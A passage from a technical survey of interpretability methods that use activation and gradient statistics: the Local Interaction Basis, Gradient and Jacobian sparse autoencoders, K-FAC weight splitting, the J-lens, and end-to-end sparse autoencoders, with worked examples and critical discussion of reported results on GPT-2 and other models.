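The argument is short for the last two layers. Leave out the means, and let $W'$ be the matrix that maps the whitened activations $\tilde f$ of the second-to-last layer to the final layer. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $W' = P \Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Because $\tilde f$ has the identity matrix as its covariance, the final layer's covariance is $W'W'^\top = P\Sigma^2P^\top$. Its principal components are therefore the columns of $P$, and the final features are

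$$\hat f^{\,\text{final}} = P^\top W' \tilde f = \Sigma Q^\top \tilde f .$$

The Jacobian of these features with respect to $\tilde f$ is $\Sigma Q^\top$, so $M = Q \Sigma^2 Q^\top$. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the columns of $Q$, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the entries of $\Sigma$. LIB's features for the second-to-last layer are therefore $\Sigma Q^\top \tilde f$, the same as the final features. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, so LIB finds the same features in every layer back to the first.

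A graph with one edge per feature is as sparse as possible, which is why we might hope for sparse graphs in real networks, but there is no proof for nonlinear networks. On a single input, a nonlinear network has a single Jacobian, whose singular vectors give the sparsest interactions. The Jacobians differ across inputs, and the LIB paper acknowledges that using one basis for all of them is a guess.

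### Gradients to the final layer

The theory paper originally proposed a global version, which the LIB paper calls the Global Interaction Basis. It differs from the local version only in the Jacobian, which contains derivatives of the final layer's features instead of the next layer's. The team switched to the local version because it takes less compute and gave similar results.

The global version can drop a direction that LIB keeps. Suppose a switch is on for half of all inputs. A direction $a$ changes a unit $u$ in the next layer only when the switch is on, and $u$ affects later layers only when the switch is off. Then $a$ never affects the output, so the gradient of the final layer with respect to $a$ is always zero, and the global version drops $a$. LIB keeps it because $a$ affects $u$ on some inputs and $u$ affects later layers on others.

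The choice also affects what the features mean. The global version ranks directions by their effect on the output, which is closer to the aim of end-to-end SAEs. The local version describes each step of the computation, which suits a graph of interactions between neighbouring layers.

### Making it affordable for transformers

LIB requires each layer to be a function of the previous one, but in a transformer the residual stream bypasses each sublayer. The team therefore rewrote the model so that every layer also takes in the residual stream and passes it on, without changing what the model computes.

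The larger problem is that attention requires $M$ to include the derivatives for every pair of positions in the text. For a layer with 768 features and a text of 1,024 tokens, computing these exactly would take about 786,000 backward passes, one for each feature at each position.

LIB uses a random estimate instead. For each text, it gives every position $s$ a random sign $\phi_s$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It then differentiates the signed sum $\sum_s \phi_s \hat f^{\,\text{next}}_{i,s}$ once for each feature $i$. Suppose the derivatives at two positions are 3 and 1. The exact calculation needs the sum of their squares, which is 10. The estimate is $(3+1)^2 = 16$ if the signs are equal and $(3-1)^2 = 4$ if they are opposite. These average to 10 because the cross terms cancel.

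Combining positions with random signs takes 768 backward passes per text instead of 786,000. In MLP layers the result is exact, because an MLP never moves information between positions. In attention layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found that one set of random signs per text was usually enough, and that the error was small compared with the error from using a limited dataset. It is always better to use extra compute for new texts than for new signs on the same text. They also tried combining features with random signs, but the errors were large, so LIB still needs a separate pass for each feature.

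The gradients take far more compute than the activations. For GPT-2 small, the team ran PCA on 51 million tokens but computed Jacobians on only 512,000, which took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

### Balanced truncation

Engineers who simplify models of large physical systems use a closely related method called balanced truncation. It relies on two matrices called Gramians. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains that one measures how easily inputs excite each internal state, and the other measures how easily that state can be inferred from the outputs. Balanced truncation finds coordinates in which the two matrices are equal and diagonal, then drops the directions with small entries.

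*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) replaces these matrices with the second moments of the states and of the gradients. It addresses the same problem with PCA as in the worked example. In some fluid flows, PCA discards disturbances that have little variance but strongly affect what happens next. Apart from centring and the final scaling, the paper's calculation gives the same directions as the global version of LIB.

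They also prove that if the states and inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the best prediction of the output from the kept directions has a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. In the worked example, LIB drops an eigenvalue of 0 and has no error, while keeping only $x$ gives an error of 4. The bound is a better justification for using the product of variance and squared gradient than the Hessian argument, which needs activations and gradients to be independent. However, neural network activations aren't Gaussian. The bound also assumes that a researcher fits the best possible function of the kept directions, which could be very different from the function the network computes with them.

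*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) uses the same combination to shrink neural networks. Hamadouche and Hussain trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then counted the directions needed to cover 99.99% of the sum of each matrix's eigenvalues. Across the four hidden layers, activation covariance alone required 998 directions, output gradients alone required 661, and the combined matrix required 277. A new network with 277 hidden units reached 95.45% accuracy, compared with 96.60% for the original.

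Combining activations and gradients can therefore rule out many directions that either one alone would keep. But the compression doesn't show that the 277 individual directions are features of the model, because any rotation of them within the space they span would preserve the same information.

### Limits of the method

Like PCA, LIB can't return more features than the layer has dimensions. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, it would find at most two features. For Chughtai and Bushnaq's MLP that computes 80,000 functions, LIB would return at most 10,000 directions, because the Jacobian from the MLP's neurons to the residual stream has a rank of at most 10,000. The team knew about this limit and chose to test the simpler hypothesis that a model's features fit in an ordinary basis.

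Averaging the gradients can also mix directions that the network treats separately. Take the network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y)$, and let $x$ and $y$ be independent, with variance 1 and positive half the time. The gradient with respect to $x$ is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the same goes for $y$. Both are 1 on a quarter of inputs, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

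The eigenvectors point along $x + y$ and $x - y$, so LIB returns the sum and the difference, neither of which the network computes before the ReLUs. The individual gradients show that the network treats $x$ and $y$ separately, but averaging loses this information.

LIB also can't separate directions that have equal eigenvalues. In the example with two colours and two shapes, suppose the next layer depends equally on colour and shape. The two directions then have the same eigenvalue, and LIB could return any rotation of them, such as a mixture of "red" and "square". If the layer depended more on colour than on shape, LIB would separate the two, but it still couldn't reliably isolate red among ten equally important colours. A sparse dictionary can sometimes separate such features because they are active on different inputs, but LIB uses only averages of squares and products, which don't include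 this information.

Finally, both averages depend on the text the researcher chooses. If a direction doesn't vary in that text, LIB drops it even if the model would use it elsewhere. The argument about weight penalties is of little help here, because it applies only to directions that were unused throughout training, and the researcher's sample is much smaller than the training data. A feature that appears once in a million tokens might not appear in the 512,000 tokens used for GPT-2 small's Jacobians. Even if it did, it would add almost nothing to $M$, however strongly the model responded to it.

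## What joint activation-gradient PCA found, and gradients in sparse dictionaries

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA on two kinds of small network and on two language models. LIB did better on several measures in the small networks, but it made little difference in the language models.

### Measuring how features interact

The comparison relies on the graph of features, with integrated gradients as edges. On one input, the attribution from feature $j$ to feature $i$ in the next layer is

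$$A_{ij} = \hat f_j \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z = \alpha \hat f} d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ maps one layer's features to the next layer's and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the earlier layer.

Averaging the gradient in this way fixes a problem with simpler attributions. For the unit $y = \text{ReLU}(2z - 1)$ at $z = 1$, the simple attribution was 2, but the effect of ablation was 1. As $z$ rises from 0 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second half. The average gradient is 1, so the integrated-gradient attribution is 1, which matches the effect of ablation.

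The LIB code instead turns each bias into a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and scales this input along with the others. The attributions are then 2 for $z$ and $-1$ for the constant input, which still add up to the unit's output of 1. This method is faster because, without separate biases, the gradient of a ReLU layer is the same all along the path, so a single gradient gives the exact integral. The team used the same shortcut for GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2's MLPs, where it is only approximate.

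The team counts how many edges a network needs by removing edges and checking whether performance holds up. Removing the edge from $j$ to $i$ takes two passes from one layer to the next. The first sets feature $j$ to zero and keeps only the resulting value of $i$. The second changes nothing and keeps the values of all the other features in the later layer. The combined values then go through the rest of the network. The team removes the weakest edges first and searches for the smallest number of remaining edges that preserves a chosen accuracy or loss.

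The accuracy of this count depends on how well the edges are ranked. If an important edge has a low attribution, the search stops early and the graph looks denser than it is. The combined values may also be ones the network would never produce by itself.

### Modular addition

The first test used five one-layer transformers, trained from different random seeds to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. All five reached 100% accuracy. Earlier research had found that such models usually represent the numbers as waves, such as $\cos(\omega(x+y))$, at a few frequencies $\omega$, and combine the waves to find the answer. So a good feature should mostly follow one frequency.

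LIB was better than PCA at excluding directions that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the first 25 features between the attention and MLP sublayers of each model, and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They found 3 in the LIB basis and about 14 in the PCA basis, though their list of the PCA features has 15 entries, six of them from one model. They counted by eye and expected some false positives. The result still supports the main claim for LIB, because these features are in the residual stream, where no projection immediately removes the unused directions.

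LIB's features weren't consistently cleaner, though. The team counted how many of the top ten features in each layer had more than 90% of their variance at a single frequency. LIB and PCA had the same total in three models. PCA had two more in the fourth, and LIB had eight more in the fifth.

The results for edges were also mixed. To keep 99.9% accuracy, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. Using gradients to the final layer instead of the next one made little difference. In one model, this global version needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

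The team also ran a clustering algorithm on the graphs, hoping each cluster would handle one frequency. This mostly worked in the model with the simplest graph, after they tuned a setting, but not reliably in the others.

### Animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10

The next test used five small MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animal or vehicle. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 46.6–48.4% of the test images correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels gets 41%, only a little worse, so the networks probably relied on simple cues like colour and brightness.

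Here LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of every network. One network stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy with 25 edges between each pair of layers, though two layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible edges between them.

LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. The team measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image from one group scores higher than one from the other. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, close to the full network's 0.946.

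The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise, or the direction could also serve a second function. To find out, the team replaced each image's value along the direction with the average value for its true group, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

This experiment shows that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It doesn't show that the network improved, because the experiment gives the network part of the correct answer. The evidence that the direction has no other function is weaker, since the benefit of that partial answer could hide some harm from deleting other information. A cleaner test would use the average for the group the network predicted, which adds no information about the correct answer.

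### Language models

In GPT-2 small, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. The remaining graph was still very large, since two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible edges, and 5% of that is about 29,000. A loss increase of 0.1 isn't negligible, and the team chose it only as a convenient threshold for comparison.

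The first four LIB features were easy to interpret because they track a token's position in the text. One marks the first position, one rises steadily along the text, and two rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97% of their variance. But PCA without gradients gave very similar results, so the gradients didn't help here.

Most of the other features the team looked at had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the start of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", though it had many exceptions. Most of another's top examples contained the word "Hawk", from the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its moderate activations. The graph showed that position affects most of what the attention layer computes, which researchers already knew. Otherwise the team couldn't make much sense of the graph, and they found no evidence of modules.

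### Possible causes of the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed on language models because it can't return more features than a layer has dimensions. They didn't test this. They mention that features from SAEs, which don't have this limit, seemed easier to interpret than LIB's. But SAEs are also trained to find sparse features, so this doesn't show that the number of features was the problem.

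A lack of data is another possible cause. LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, where it needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. For that model, the team computed Jacobians on 10 million tokens, about twenty times as many as for GPT-2 small. The extra data might have improved the basis, or the smaller model might suit LIB better. The team didn't try more data on GPT-2 small because even removing 90% of edges instead of 80% wouldn't have made the graph useful. LIB also uses one basis for all inputs, which could fail even with unlimited data if the model's Jacobians vary a lot.

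The team hoped to extend LIB to more features than dimensions. Sparse dictionaries already allow this, and two other groups have since added gradients to them.

### Gradient SAEs

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random changes to activations in GPT-2 to test whether reconstruction error is a good guide to the effect on the output. The size of a change was only weakly correlated with its effect on the loss, and changes of the same size could differ in effect by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on direction. An estimate from the gradient predicted the effect better than size did, especially for small changes in later layers.

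Their Gradient SAE modifies the TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. A Gradient SAE instead keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

$$z_i \left(1 + \beta \left| d_i \cdot \nabla_a \mathcal L \right| \right),$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\nabla_a \mathcal L$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the layer's activation. The kept latents have their ordinary values $z_i$, and training still minimises reconstruction error.

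Suppose $k = 1$ and $\beta = 10^5$, the value in the paper. One latent has an activation of 3 and a loss derivative of $10^{-5}$ along its direction, so its score is $3(1 + 1) = 6$. Another has an activation of 2 and a derivative of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, so its score is $2(1 + 4) = 10$. A TopK SAE would keep the first latent, while a Gradient SAE keeps the second. The decoder must then reconstruct the model's activation from directions that affect the loss, and the encoder learns only through the selected latents.

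On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and increased the model's loss slightly less at the same L0. At an L0 of 32, 34% of their latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK SAEs and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Three human raters found the latents of Gradient and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable.

The largest difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change the output. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens whose output directions best matched the latent's own direction. On average, steering with a Gradient SAE latent raised the probability of these tokens more than five times as much as steering with a TopK SAE latent, and it affected other tokens less. The strongest latents had about the same effect in both. The averages differed because fewer of the Gradient SAE's latents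 had almost no effect.

These results don't settle whether the latents are features of the model. The loss depends on the actual next token, so the selection rule uses information the model doesn't have when it predicts that token. This might explain some of the improvement in loss. It can't directly explain the steering results, which don't use the selection rule. But the steering test favors latents that directly affect the output words, so a latent that mainly feeds a later MLP would score badly even if the model relied on it.

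Gradient SAEs may also make feature splitting worse. Their latents were closer together than those of TopK SAEs, especially in directions with a strong effect on the loss. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it could be near zero for a direction where a larger change would matter.

### Jacobian SAEs

A Gradient SAE uses the computation to choose latents for one layer, but it doesn't look for simple connections between layers. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained for such connections directly. They fit one TopK SAE to an MLP's input $x$ and another to its output $y$, and penalise the derivatives that link the two sets of latents:

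$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat y \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| J_{ij} \right| .$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output latent $i$ with respect to input latent $j$, taken through the input decoder, the MLP and the output encoder. The penalty pushes most of these derivatives towards zero, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. LIB has the same aim, but its directions must be perpendicular in the whitened space.

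With 32,000 latents on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, far too many to compute. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so for $k = 32$ only 1,024 entries can be nonzero. For simple MLPs like those in GPT-2, three matrix multiplications give all of these. Training the pair on a small model took 72 minutes, slightly more than training two ordinary SAEs separately at 33 minutes each.

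In Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. At moderate values of $\lambda$, the reconstructions preserved the model's performance almost as well as those of ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were similar. At high values, quality fell, but almost only in the output SAE.

They then repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. The Jacobian was less sparse than in the trained model, and the penalty increased its sparsity by less. This suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect something the model learned. Automated interpretability scores often fail to show such a difference between trained and random models.

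To test whether the derivatives also predict the effect of larger changes, the team lowered individual input latents by 1, from a median value of 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the derivative predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly. In about 2%, the derivative was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, usually because it crossed a threshold. With 1,024 active pairs per token, the penalty would miss about 20 connections per token.

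A sparse Jacobian on each token also doesn't guarantee a simple graph overall. Suppose an MLP copies colour and shape unchanged, and each connection between matching input and output latents has a derivative of 1. If red and square have separate latents, a red square uses two connections, for a total of 2. If "red square" has a single composed latent on each side, it uses one connection, for a total of 1. The penalty therefore favours the composed code, although for ten colours and ten shapes that code needs 100 connections and the separate code needs only 20. The penalty depends on the connections active on each token, whereas Chughtai and Bushnaq judge a causal graph's simplicity by counting all the different connections the model uses.

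So far, Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time, and the fast calculation applies to older MLP designs. Farnik and colleagues expect the calculation to extend easily to the gated MLPs in most recent models. They looked at some of the strongest pairs of latents and could generally interpret them, but left a proper study to later work.

### Splitting weights by curvature

Activation and gradient statistics can also divide up a weight matrix. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this with K-FAC, which estimates how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. K-FAC factors this curvature into activation products and gradient products, as the derivation of LIB does. Bushnaq co-authored both this paper and the LIB paper.

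For a weight matrix $W$, the method computes the second moments of the activations going in and of the loss gradients coming back. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the activations, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those for the gradients. Each pair gives a component of the weights,

$$(u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top ,$$

which reads from direction $v_j$ and writes to direction $u_i$. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. If the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. Keeping the first two preserves 45 of the total of 50, or 90%.

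Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. In one MLP layer, input directions in the bottom half of the ranking responded 23% more strongly to passages the model had memorised than to other text, while directions in the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Deleting the low-curvature components stopped the model from reciting many memorised passages, including ones the researchers hadn't targeted. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or answering questions from a supplied text.

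The researchers' explanation is that the loss curves sharply in some directions for each memorised passage, but these directions differ between passages, so the loss looks almost flat along each one when averaged over a large dataset. LIB's average over Jacobians underweights rare features in the same way. The damage to arithmetic shows that a model can depend on directions that such averages rank near the bottom. However, the experiment compares large groups of directions and doesn't show that any single component has a meaning.

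K-FAC also assumes that activations and gradients are independent. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses K-FAC to weight the examples for a steering method, notes that this isn't true in practice and that a refinement called EK-FAC corrects for it. *AI Engram* (2026), which looks for traces of memories in weights, is also based on K-FAC but assumes that the gradients are equally strong in all directions, so only the activation statistics affect its result.

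### Average Jacobians and the J-space

The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also uses Jacobians. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the derivatives of the final residual stream at the current and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

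The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output that token at the current position or a later one. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights.

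The J-lens isn't a form of joint activation-gradient PCA, because it doesn't use the covariance of the activations. It also averages the Jacobians $J$, while LIB averages $J^\top J$. If a derivative is $+2$ in half of all contexts and $-2$ in the other half, its average is 0 but its average square is 4, so LIB would keep this direction even though the direction would contribute nothing to the J-lens. However, the J-lens can have many more directions than the layer has dimensions.

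The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainders.

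Ranking these directions by variance would therefore badly underestimate their effect on the model's answers. But the J-lens picks directions for their effect on output words, so a test that asks the model to name something strongly favours them. These directions didn't stand out in Ferreira da Silva's perturbation test, which involved no naming. The J-lens also has directions only for single-token concepts, so it can miss features with no one-token name.

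## End-to-end sparse autoencoders: training on the model's output

Derivatives influence which latents gradient SAEs and Jacobian SAEs learn, but both are still trained to reconstruct activations. Braun and colleagues instead train an end-to-end SAE to keep the model's predictions the same when the SAE's output replaces the real activation, without requiring it to reconstruct that activation. The end-to-end SAE has the same architecture as an ordinary local SAE and differs only in its loss.

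### The training loop

To train an SAE on layer $l$, the researcher repeats these steps on one batch of text after another.

1. Run the original model, and save layer $l$'s activation $a$ and the next-token probabilities $p$ at every position.
2. Pass each $a$ through the SAE to get the latents $z$ and the output $\hat a$.
3. Put $\hat a$ in place of $a$ at every position and run the rest of the model, which gives new probabilities $q$.
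4. Compute the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, and add the L1 penalty $\phi \sum_i |z_i|$.
5. Backpropagate this loss through the later layers into the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The model's weights stay frozen. An earlier method, codebook features, trained them too, but this lets the model adapt to the dictionary, which then no longer describes the original network.

An end-to-end SAE is trained to match the model's own prediction, so it learns to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. A Gradient SAE instead uses the token that actually came next.

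The later layers include attention, so an error at one token can also change the predictions at later tokens, and the loss includes those changes. Training therefore needs whole passages of text, while a local SAE can train on saved activations in shuffled order.

### How the loss weights an error

Let $J$ be the Jacobian from layer $l$'s activation to the logits. Considering one position by itself, the gradient that reaches the SAE's output is

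$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial \hat a} = J^\top (q - p).$$

The difference $q - p$ measures how far the prediction has moved, and $J^\top$ converts it into a direction in the activation. If $e = \hat a - a$ is a small error, the divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top S J\, e, \qquad S = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top .$$

An error that $J$ maps to zero adds almost nothing to the loss, even if it accounts for a large share of the variance. The global version of LIB uses a similar matrix, $J^\top J$, but averages it over the dataset, whereas end-to-end training weights errors separately on each input.

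The layer in the LIB example has two activations, $x$ and $y$, and $g = 0.1x + 2y$. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and $g$ is the first token's logit minus the second's, so the first token has probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. At $x = 5$ and $y = 0.25$, $g$ is 1 and the probability is 0.731. The table compares two imperfect reconstructions of these activations.

| Reconstruction | Squared error | $g$ | Probability | KL divergence |
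|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,\ 0.25)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.0010 |
| $(5,\ 0)$ | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.026 |

The first reconstruction has 16 times the squared error of the second but only about 1/26 of its KL divergence. The gradient of the squared error is also larger for the first reconstruction, with length 2 compared with 0.5 for the second, while the gradient of the KL divergence is larger for the second, with length about 0.22 compared with about 0.04 for the first.

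However, the KL gradient can mainly change a coordinate that was already correct. In the first reconstruction, $x$ is wrong and $y$ is right, but the gradient is $(q-p)(0.1,\ 2)$, which points almost entirely along $y$. Raising $y$ to 0.3 brings $g$ back to 1 and the KL divergence to zero, although both coordinates are now wrong. This is harmless if the model uses only $g$. But in a deep network, the layers between the autoencoder and the output might process $(4,\ 0.3)$ quite differently from $(5,\ 0.25)$ and still produce the same prediction.

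### Adding the later layers to the loss

Braun and colleagues saw this risk and trained a second kind of end-to-end SAE to reduce it. The three losses in their comparison are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{local}} &= \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_i |z_i| \\
L_{\text{e2e}} &= \text{KL} + \phi \sum_i |z_i| \\
L_{\text{e2e+ds}} &= \text{KL} + \phi \sum_i |z_i| + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .
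\end{aligned}
$$

In the third loss, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are layer $k$'s activations without and with the SAE in place. The extra term, called downstream reconstruction, penalises the SAE if the later layers' activations differ from the original ones, even when the final prediction is the same.

The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still leave out anything in layer $l$ that has no effect on later layers. But the later activations may contain information that the output doesn't depend on, and the SAE is now trained to preserve that too. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term could therefore bring back some less important features. They set $\beta$ to 2.5 for two of their layers and 0.05 for the third, and didn't explore other versions of the loss much.

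### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents, 60 times the width of the stream. It trained on about 410 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

KL divergence and squared error have different scales, so the same value of $\phi$ has different effects in the three losses. The team trained each kind of SAE at many values of $\phi$ and compared the resulting curves. They chose most of the other settings to suit local SAEs and reused them for the end-to-end ones, so the comparison probably doesn't favour the new method.

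The table shows runs with roughly similar increases in cross-entropy loss.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | with downstream term | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
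| 10 | local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | with downstream term | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

The conference version of the paper gives the layer 6 loss increases twice. The second set is 0.144, 0.145 and 0.124, and the differences from the first set are unimportant.

At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE used 27.5 active latents per token to reach about the same loss increase as the local SAE did with 69.4. The version with the downstream term used 36.8 and had a slightly lower loss increase. The pattern is similar at the other two layers, though at layer 10 both end-to-end SAEs had a somewhat higher loss increase than the local one.

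One can also match the runs on L0 and compare their loss increases. Here the numbers in brackets are each run's L0.

| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

Braun and colleagues interpolated between layer 6 runs with an L0 of 50 to 300 and found that, at the same L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase. The gain was smaller at layer 10, where the end-to-end runs in the table had 65% and 71% of the local SAE's loss increase, though with slightly fewer active latents.

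The result for live latents is weaker than the result for L0. At a similar loss increase, end-to-end SAEs had fewer live latents at every layer. But at a similar L0, the plain end-to-end SAE had more live latents than the local SAE at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000). The number of live latents also partly reflects training choices. For all three losses, a higher learning rate left fewer latents alive with little effect on the tradeoff between L0 and loss.

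End-to-end SAEs also had a clear advantage in a smaller set of runs on TinyStories-1M, an eight-layer model with a million parameters. Most of those runs left out the downstream term.

### Training time

End-to-end training is slower because every step runs the later layers forwards and backwards. On one A100 GPU, a local SAE at layer 2 took 3 hours 45 minutes to train and an end-to-end SAE took 12 hours 24 minutes. At layer 10, which has fewer layers after it, the times were 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes. The paper reports an overall slowdown of 2 to 3.5 times. Adding the downstream term takes only a few more minutes, because end-to-end training already computes the later activations.

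Extra compute doesn't explain the advantage of end-to-end SAEs over local ones, at least for this model and architecture. At layer 6, the team doubled the local SAE's training data to 800,000 sequences and, in separate runs, enlarged its dictionary to 76,800 latents. Neither change noticeably improved its tradeoff between L0 and loss. Training a local SAE on the doubled data should take about nine and a half hours, close to the eleven and a half that an end-to-end SAE took at that layer.

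### The Goodhart objection

By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers had used the loss increase to judge SAEs trained on a different objective. End-to-end training optimises almost exactly this quantity, so it's no surprise that end-to-end SAEs score better on it.

Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

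I think the reply is right about the goal but doesn't answer the whole objection. When a local SAE preserves the model's predictions, this is some evidence that it found directions the model uses, because it wasn't trained to preserve them. For an end-to-end SAE, the same result shows only that the training worked. The SAE may have found the model's features, or it may have found other inputs to the later layers that happen to give the same predictions. The second possibility is a practical concern because the plain end-to-end SAE changes the later activations much more than a local SAE does.

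We therefore need tests that the training didn't target. The conference version of the paper adds a test of whether the model still makes verbs agree with their subjects when an SAE is in place. After "The secretary near the cars", for example, GPT-2 should prefer "has" to "have". The team measured the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, on a scale where 100% is the original model's difference and 0% is the difference after ablating the whole residual stream. They used 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types.

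The results had no clear pattern. Among the runs with similar L0 at layer 10, the local SAE kept 69% of the difference on the hardest type of sentence, while the end-to-end SAE kept 89% and the version with the downstream term kept 84%. But at layer 6, the version with the downstream term kept 79% on sentences like the one about the secretary, while the local SAE kept 93%.

In another test at layer 6, the team kept only the most important latents for each type of sentence and replaced the others with their average values. The plain end-to-end SAE preserved the behaviour with comparatively few latents. The version with the downstream term needed about as many as the local SAE, even though it was designed to be more faithful than the plain end-to-end SAE.

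Braun and colleagues conclude that end-to-end training has no obvious benefit on this task. Four types of sentence may be too few to detect a difference. But end-to-end training reduced the loss increase by more than half on ordinary text, so one might have expected it to help more here.

### A short finetune on a larger model

These results are all from 2024, and the larger of the two models, GPT-2 small, has only 124 million parameters. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) tested whether an SAE needs end-to-end training from the start or only a little at the end. The tests used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with over 2 billion parameters, and the smaller Pythia-160M.

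In the main comparison, each SAE saw 500 million tokens. One group trained on squared error for the first 475 million tokens, then finetuned on the last 25 million with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \text{KL} \right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL}} .$$

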